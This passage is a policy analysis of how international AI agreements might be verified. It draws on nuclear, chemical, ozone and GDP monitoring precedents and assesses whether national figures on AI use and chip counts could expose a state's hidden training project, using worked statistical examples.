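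If inspectors could stop new chips from reaching hidden sites, the hidden stock would gradually wear out, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Until tracking begins, each year's production adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find.

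## How treaty monitors have used national statistics

Counting a country's AI chips would resemble what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done with uranium and plutonium for more than 50 years. The treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer also rely on governments' self-reported figures. Outside treaties, economists have tested whether governments report economic growth honestly. In all four cases, outsiders could challenge a government's figure only when they had something else to compare it with.

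### Balancing the books on plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts. The basic check works like a shop's stocktaking. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF, or material unaccounted for, is the difference between the stock calculated from the records and the stock people physically measure. It should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, but it rarely is in a plant that handles liquids and powders, because no measurement is exact.

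Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 104 kg. The books imply 110 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. If each of the four measurements has an independent standard error of 0.5 percent, the standard error of the balance is

√(0.5² + 4² + 3.95² + 0.52²) = 5.7 kg

The missing 6 kg could therefore easily be measurement error. But the IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, its estimate of what one bomb requires. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will raise the alarm only when the measured loss exceeds 9.3 kg, and will catch a real loss of 8 kg only about 40 percent of the time. To catch it 90 percent of the time, they would need to cut the standard error to 2.7 kg.

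*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting any diversion of the most sensitive material. The agency therefore supplements countries' accounts of their nuclear material with seals, cameras, laboratory samples and surprise visits. Some critics think the target is too lax, and that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the quantity the IAEA officially assumes.

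No state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. The failures involved undeclared facilities. Iraq nearly built a weapon around 1990 using secret facilities, and the IAEA then negotiated additional agreements that let its inspectors visit many more places.

The IAEA also began to look at each country as a whole and to plan its inspections accordingly. If it believes that a state has no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, for example, it can put less effort into monitoring that fuel and more into monitoring uranium enrichment. It had written 62 of these state-level plans by the end of 2017. To look for undeclared facilities, it uses published information and tips from national intelligence agencies, which watch the trade in nuclear equipment.

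Trade records helped inspectors in Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. The government told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. This contradiction proved little by itself, but it gave inspectors a specific question to ask. The Syrian agency also stopped deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

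Baker argues that detailed declarations are useful even when they are false, because detailed lies are easier to catch. One visit to a missile base can disprove the number declared for that base, whereas disproving a national total requires knowing about many bases. When the numbers don't add up, the IAEA can request an explanation, repeat a measurement or ask for a special inspection. It can report a state to the UN Security Council if it can't verify that the state is complying, even without proof that the state has diverted anything. In practice, it seems to do so only when the evidence of a serious violation is fairly clear.

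### When exporters and importers disagree

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states declare each year how much of certain chemicals they exported to and imported from each other state. These chemicals can be used to make weapons but also have civilian uses, so the treaty permits the trade. The exporter and the importer both report the same trade, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares their declarations.

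Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, importing and exporting states usually declare different figures for the same chemical transfer. In 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies, which involved 89 states, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). In 2019, the figure was 581 of 817, or 71 percent, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

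Most of the causes listed in OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are innocent. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or write "1,500 tonnes" in a country where the comma is a decimal point. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a discrepancy in both years. Governments sometimes don't know about chemicals passing through their free ports.

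Two countries can declare different figures for the same trade even when their reporting rules are the same. Suppose both require companies to report only trade of at least one tonne. One exporter sells 1.2 tonnes, and several others sell less than a tonne each, for a combined 1.4 tonnes. If a single importer buys all of it, the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country declares 2.6.

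The OPCW writes to both states to ask them to explain the discrepancy. It now provides a form with a list of possible causes, and a state that selects "drafting error" agrees to have its declaration corrected. But a state can reply that it has checked its figure and found nothing wrong, which leaves the discrepancy unexplained. Member states have agreed on guidelines to make their reporting more uniform, and officials from 128 of them discussed how to resolve discrepancies at a meeting in November 2024. Some national differences remain legitimate. Britain, for example, has no minimum quantity for declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

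None of this has noticeably reduced the share of transfers with discrepancies, although the annual counts don't show how many discrepancies the states later explained. With so many honest mistakes, a deliberate false report is hard to spot. If five of the 567 discrepancies concealed a diversion to weapons, investigators who picked cases at random would have to check an average of about 113 for each diversion they found.

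The OPCW uses site inspections as well as trade figures. In 2024 it inspected 200 industrial sites, about 4 percent of those open to inspection. It can also question a state about its declared weapons, but this may not produce answers. Syria amended its original declaration 20 times between 2014 and 2024, but 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still unresolved.

### The CFC-11 in the air

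The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned almost all production of the gas CFC-11 worldwide from 2010. Manufacturers had used it mainly to make insulating foam. Governments report their production each year, and the reported total was close to zero from 2006.

Scientists can check this without visiting a factory, because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades:

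emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air

In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes of a gas and 1/52 of it breaks down each year. With no emissions, the total would fall by 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 35,000 tonnes, someone must have emitted 65,000.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, give or take 5,000. Changes in the upper atmosphere could account for as much as half of the apparent increase. Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but the increase didn't seem to match those leaks, so Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

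A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The scientists used weather data to work out where that air had come from. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

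Other evidence supported this conclusion. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency reported in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that they had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers in 2018. Emissions of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11 were also unusually high in the region.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 level. The air measurements didn't show whether the Chinese government had known about the illegal production. A national figure can be wrong because officials lie or because factory owners hide information from them.

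The measurements also gave a poor idea of how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because foam releases the gas slowly. Later estimates of how much had built up in foam and other products by 2020 ranged from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Because the monitoring network has gaps, nobody could locate the rest of the increase with the same confidence.

Legal exemptions can make this kind of check less conclusive. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical. But factories are still allowed to use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals, so those emissions don't by themselves show that anyone broke the rules.

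### Economic growth and night lights

Governments report their own economic growth too, and most would like it to look high. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported growth with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night, for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake that.

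Martinez estimated how much reported GDP rises with night-time light, and whether this depends on how authoritarian the government is. Suppose a 10 percent increase in light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05 percent more in autocracies. If the true relationship is the same in both, the autocracies are overstating their growth by 35 percent, which is Martinez's main estimate. True growth of 2 percent a year would then be reported as 2.7 percent, and over 20 years an economy that had grown by 49 percent would appear to have grown by 70 percent.

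The relationship might differ for reasons other than exaggeration, such as how quickly a country connects its villages to the grid. Martinez (2017) tested several such explanations in an early version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, and none removed the effect. The effect was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments had more reason to exaggerate. Among poor countries that had been receiving international aid, it appeared only after their reported income had passed the limit for further aid, because until then a higher GDP could have cost them money.

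Martinez found that governments inflated the GDP figures for investment and government spending, for which they supply the data. The effect was absent from exports and imports, which trading partners also record, and from private consumption, which household surveys help to measure. It was also absent in countries that follow an IMF standard for publishing statistics, although governments with honest figures may be more willing to adopt the standard.

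The 35 percent is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular government lied. The early version, which used data up to 2008, put the overstatement at 15 to 30 percent in the most authoritarian countries. Night-light data also have errors, and *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) allows for these to differ between countries. Economists have argued for years about China. Some find that it exaggerates its growth, and others that it may understate it.

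Incentives to misreport differ in direction as well as strength. China's targets for AI adoption give officials a reason to report high figures, whereas a treaty limit on AI chips would give them a reason to report low ones.

### What made a figure usable

The four cases differ in what the government's figure measured and in what outsiders could do with it.

| Reported figure | Physical quantity? | Second measurement | Is the error known? | Right to an explanation |
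|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Inspectors' measurements | Yes, for each balance | Yes, backed by inspections |
| Chemical trade | Yes | The trading partner's declaration | No | Yes, mostly by letter |
| CFC-11 production | Yes | Air samples | Yes, but it is large | Yes, through a committee of member states |
| GDP growth | No | Night lights | Only roughly | No |

Exporting and importing countries each declare their chemical trade in tonnes, and the OPCW can ask them about discrepancies. But nobody knows how far apart two honest declarations are likely to be, so the OPCW can't tell from a 40-tonne gap alone whether a country is cheating. With plutonium, inspectors can calculate how large a gap measurement error would probably produce and compare the actual gap with it.

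The second measurement also has to be independent. Two governments could hide a chemical shipment by agreeing to leave it out of both declarations, but they couldn't make atmospheric measurements match. Air samples also cover undeclared factories, whereas even a perfect plutonium balance covers only the plants in the accounts.

### Lessons from inspections for AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements. Experts can independently check a missile count, but they have no agreed way to tell from a model's internals whether it will do something harmful. This is a strong objection to treaties about what models can do, but a weaker one to treaties about chips and electricity, which inspectors can count and measure.

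Two analyses from Uppsala University in Sweden, both from a two-day workshop in April 2026, use a database of past treaties to suggest how AI inspections might work. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from the parties themselves.

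These percentages are 18 of 38 mechanisms and 3 of 61, so the comparison is based on small numbers. It also covers only what negotiators chose and doesn't measure whether those choices caught violators.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body that would continuously monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with usage data that companies volunteer. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. The paper doesn't test whether any of these data could reveal a violation.

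They acknowledge three ways in which AI differs from weapons. First, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. This contrast is less sharp for the chemicals in the trade declarations, which do have civilian uses. Second, pay is a problem, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Third, AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

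The other analysis, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines six features, including the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest at 58.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scores 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score 14 points higher on average, but there are many exceptions.

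The scores describe written rules, and Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to access and the number of mechanisms. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides wanted strict checks and could demand them. This explanation fits the American-Soviet treaties, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has the fourth-highest score, 48.8, even though only Iran was subject to its inspections. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting requirements more readily than deep access to models and training data.

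Baker's study of nuclear verification gives some reason to think that a verification system that starts weak needn't stay weak. It concludes that the foreseeable problems in verifying rules on training large models with specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame, provided that engineers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can expand quickly if they later want to. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

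## Whether figures on AI use could show that a state is breaking an agreement

None of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared includes statistics on how many people or firms use AI. Five of the eight include the closest measure in their tables, a requirement for operators to report how they use their chips. But figures on AI use already exist, cost little to collect and require no access to secret sites, so a government might hope to use them to check whether a rival is complying with an agreement.

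### Four premises

Figures on AI use can reveal a violation only if all of these are true:

1. Breaking the agreement changes some figure on AI use.
2. Lawful growth in AI use would not change the figure in the same way.
3. Other states can obtain the figure and have reason to trust it.
4. They get it early enough to respond.

The table shows how well each premise holds for five promises that a state might make.

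| Promise | Does a violation leave a trace? | Does it differ from lawful growth? | Can others get figures they trust? | Do the figures arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train no model above a limit | Hardly any before release | No | Partly | Probably not |
| Do no frontier research | Almost none | No | No | No |
| Release no untested model | Yes | Yes, if the figures name the model | Mostly | Soon after release |
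| Make no military use of AI | Almost none | No | No | No |
| Share access to AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually |

### Traces and lawful growth

A model in training has no users, so a state could train a forbidden one for months without increasing the number of AI users counted in household surveys. The training might affect usage figures indirectly by taking chips away from paying customers. If 700,000 chips serve civilians and the state moves 100,000 of them to a secret project, civilian capacity falls by a seventh. But China's official token count rose fivefold in the first half of 2026, or by about a seventh every two weeks, so the loss could look like a two-week pause in growth. If the state had hidden the chips from the start, diverting them to the project would not reduce the recorded civilian capacity.

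Separate figures for training and inference would be of limited help in showing a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that developers may increasingly produce training data by running existing models, so part of the work of training looks like ordinary use. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the ratio of training to inference would also probably be too coarse to detect covert development.

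Research is even harder to detect, because a useful experiment may need only a few chips and public surveys miss the unreleased models that laboratories use internally.

Limits on military use would be hard to check because such use hardly shows up in published figures. A rule against releasing untested models to the public would be much easier to check, because app downloads and web traffic would show within days if millions of people were using one. However, a company could release an untested model under the name of an approved one.

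Figures on AI use bear more directly on a promise to share AI, because use is close to what was promised. Low use in the receiving country would be evidence that people there hadn't been given access, though poor internet connections or a preference for another product could also explain it.

### Honest figures, early enough

The governments with the best figures on AI use have reasons to distort them. A state with more chips than the agreement allows would want to understate how many it has. It would also want to overstate civilian demand, to explain the chips that others can see. Data from foreign companies avoid this problem but cover Chinese users poorly.

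Figures on AI use can also appear after a prohibited training run has ended. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100s need about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations, the highest training limit among the proposals. A run that started on 1 April 2026 would have finished in late July, but Microsoft's figures for April to June did not appear until 21 September. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

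Figures published infrequently might be enough to catch a small violation in time. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, even an annual survey would be frequent enough, provided it could detect the project. But a project could cross a training limit long before it gained a decisive advantage, so a treaty that sets a fixed limit needs evidence sooner.

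### Subtracting civilian demand from the chip stock

The most promising way to use these figures is to combine them with a chip count. Inspectors would estimate how many chips a state has, subtract the number its civilian users need, and ask what the rest are used for. Researchers have proposed this kind of compute accounting for single data centres, and this method would extend it to a whole country.

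The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose inspectors count 1,000,000 chips, with a standard error of 5 percent, and estimate that civilian users need 700,000, with a standard error of 30 percent. The remainder is 300,000 chips. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is

√(50,000² + 210,000²) ≈ 216,000 chips

An honest state would have a remainder too, because some chips are spare, in transit, or busy with permitted research and defence work. Even if inspectors knew that these account for 200,000 chips, a hidden project of 100,000 chips would raise the expected remainder to only 300,000, and that increase is less than half the standard error. If inspectors accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they could raise the alarm only when the measured remainder exceeded 555,000, and they would miss the project 88 percent of the time.

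The next table shows how much better the estimates would have to be.

| Error in chip stock, % | Error in civilian demand, % | Error in remainder, chips | Chance of catching the project, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 216,000 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 98,000 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 61,000 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,000 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 34,000 | 90 |

Even if inspectors knew civilian demand exactly, they would have only a 64 percent chance of detecting the project, because the 5 percent error in the chip count is half the project's size. To reach 90 percent, roughly what nuclear inspectors aim for, they would need to know the chip stock to within 2 percent and demand to within 4 percent. With the original errors, they could reach 90 percent only if the project used about 630,000 chips or more.

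The errors may not be independent, but that would not change the conclusion. The remainder's standard error would fall to 160,000 if the errors always affected it in opposite directions and rise to 260,000 if they always affected it in the same direction.

Deliberate misreporting would do more damage. A state that understated its stock by 5 percent and overstated civilian demand by 10 percent would appear to have 950,000 chips and need 770,000 of them. That would leave 180,000, fewer than the inspectors expect from an honest state.

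### Two estimates of China's chips

In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's compute both by counting chips and by working backwards from AI use. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and chips rented abroad to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The range extends 36 percent below the central estimate and 71 percent above it, whereas a 5 percent standard error would give about 8 percent either way. Rented chips outside China make up more than a third of the total, so a treaty would also have to specify whether they count.

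Nick Corvino's companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, starts from how people and companies use AI. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running at any moment. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training raises this to a minimum of 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20 percent of the whole fleet is working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's figure. The two writers didn't compare results until they had finished.

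The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the total depends heavily on the assumed percentage. Assuming 10 percent instead of 20 gives 5.6 million chips, and assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million. Across that range, each percentage point changes the total by an average of 186,000 chips, more than the entire hidden project uses in the invented example.

Corvino also seems to count idle time twice. The minimum of 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests. The 20 percent is meant to be the share of all chips that are running, so only the running compute should be divided by it. Training adds an average of about 34,000 H100-equivalents to the 237,000, and dividing the sum by 20 percent gives roughly 1.4 million, half of Corvino's estimate.

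More accurate counts of users would do little to show whether a state is breaking an agreement. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users need about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so another 100 million would need only about 330 more. Business use matters much more, but companies disclose little about it. Corvino's estimate for a group that includes surveillance and military-related AI is 45,000 H100-equivalents. This is the least certain of the estimates, partly because military use leaves "essentially no public trace".

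Converting tokens into chips is just as uncertain. Corvino's figures imply that one H100 handles 12.5 million tokens an hour for casual users but only 0.8 million for large business customers. China's official total of 500 trillion tokens a day would therefore require 1.7 million chips at the higher rate and 26 million at the lower rate, which is more than the world had in March 2026. The true rate depends on the size of the models and on how many of the tokens are text the models process again, which takes less computation than generating new text. Even if a government published an honest token count, its rivals could still be unable to tell how many chips it was using.

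Chip counts also have large errors, as the wide range of smuggling estimates shows, but an analyst can start from sales and production figures. Epoch AI calls future demand for tokens "tough to estimate" and says it has a "much more concrete picture" of supply. The larger error for demand in the invented example is therefore justified, and the real error may be more than 30 percent.

### More assurance exposes more secrets

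To estimate civilian demand to within 4 percent, inspectors would need detailed records from AI developers and cloud companies. Those records could also show which facilities do national-security work, how quickly the state could redirect its chips in a crisis, and how a laboratory organises its training. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it win an arms race or a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is an important reason why arms control is rare.

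Daley thinks the problem could reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which makes its compliance harder to confirm. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and the first government becomes more worried about espionage. Better AI makes inspection more effective but also increases the espionage risk, because a system that can spot a forbidden training run in the data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might extract from records it hands over today.

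However precise the measurements are, governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from seismology. Each was a political judgement about risk, and the treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

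One reply is to build equipment that reveals only whether the state is complying. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests inside secure computers that give a yes or no answer and keep the underlying data private. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check what such a system collected and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works across a whole treaty against a determined state. Even if the equipment revealed nothing beyond its answers, intelligence agencies could still combine them with satellite images and hiring records.

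Public figures on AI use largely avoid this trade-off. National surveys report averages, which reveal few military secrets but also hide any secret project.

### Counting a general-purpose technology

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object in principle to counting and capping AI. They argue that limiting missiles limits a threat because a missile is a weapon wherever it is, whereas the same AI model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change in what its owner holds. They conclude that inspections and ceilings do not suit computing time, models or engineers, and that the United States should concentrate on denying China the inputs it needs.

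This is a strong objection to using AI adoption figures as evidence, since a country's total number of users or tokens doesn't separate harmful use from harmless use. It is weaker against counting chips. Baker and colleagues note that advanced AI chips are fairly specialised, so inspectors can track them with less intrusion into unrelated activities. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls that extend even to chips already sold, which also requires knowing where chips go. However, an export control can do some good even if some chips get past it, whereas a state that keeps a treaty while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no treaty.

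Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AI resembles electricity and that a total ban on its military use is unworkable. They think states could still ban some uses if the rules were clear and others could check compliance. For example, a treaty could limit the size or payload of AI-enabled weapons, which inspectors can see, or restrict computing hardware. Their survey of past agreements gives the sceptics some support, because arms control has mostly succeeded with weapons that were not especially valuable, and the United States and China both consider frontier AI very valuable.

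### How much suspicion a weak sign justifies

Evidence can be too weak to prove a violation and still be worth having. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation after someone observes a sign of one:

new probability = pv / (pv + (1 − p)h)

Here p is the probability of a violation before the sign is seen, v is how often violators show the sign, and h is how often honest parties show it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 2,000 declared data centres and 100 of them, or 5 percent, are breaking the rules. A weak sign, such as a fall in reported customer use while power consumption stays the same, appears at 30 percent of the violators and 20 percent of the honest sites. That makes 30 violators and 380 honest sites, so a site with the sign has a 30 in 410 chance of being a violator, or about 7 percent. If a stronger sign appears at 60 percent of violators and only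 5 percent of honest sites, then 60 violators and 95 honest sites have it, and the chance rises to about 39 percent.

An alarm from the original chip-remainder calculation falls between these two. The calculation has a 12 percent chance of catching a violation and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so an alarm would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 5 percent to about 11 percent.

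About six independent signs as weak as the one in the example would together be as informative as the strong one. But figures on AI use are often not independent, because they share a source or a bias. Three estimates that all rely on the same company's web traffic, for example, are closer to one sign than to three.

A government would be reckless to impose sanctions over a 7 percent chance of a violation, but asking the suspected state for an explanation does little harm. Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. Figures on AI use can justify the request and the investigation, but hardly the more severe responses.

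### Supporting roles

The same invented numbers show how AI-use figures could help inspectors choose where to look. If they visited 155 data centres at random, they would expect to find about eight violators. If they visited the 155 with the strong sign, they would find 60. The weak sign helps much less. Inspectors would find 30 violators at the 410 sites that have it, compared with about 20 at 410 sites chosen at random. This works only for declared sites, because the operator of a hidden data centre doesn't report its customers.

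AI-use figures could also test whether a state's declarations are consistent. Suppose a state declares that 120,000 chips serve one public chatbot, and a test at one site shows that each chip can process 5 million tokens an hour. Together, the chips could process 14.4 trillion tokens a day. If the company running the chatbot tells investors that it processes 6 trillion a day, 58 percent of the capacity is unexplained. Idle time might account for much of that, but inspectors could ask about that specific gap. This check is far more useful than a national total because inspectors would measure tokens per chip instead of guessing.

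The figures could be more useful for checking whether countries receive the access they were promised. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, countries other than the United States and China would follow the rules in return for access to AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates. A receiving country could survey its own people to learn whether the access was reaching them. It could also measure how many months the models on offer were behind the most advanced ones, since access is much less useful if the models are two years old. If use were low, officials could try the service themselves to find out whether the supplier was withholding it.

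Finally, figures on who uses AI hardware could help negotiators set and revise thresholds. A lower threshold catches smaller violations but also brings more lawful owners under inspection. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so the threshold of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues equals about 48 gaming cards. A survey could ask firms and universities how much of this hardware they own and whether they run AI models on it. If 50,000 of them owned the equivalent of between 8 and 16 H100s, halving the threshold would add at least 50,000 owners to the register.
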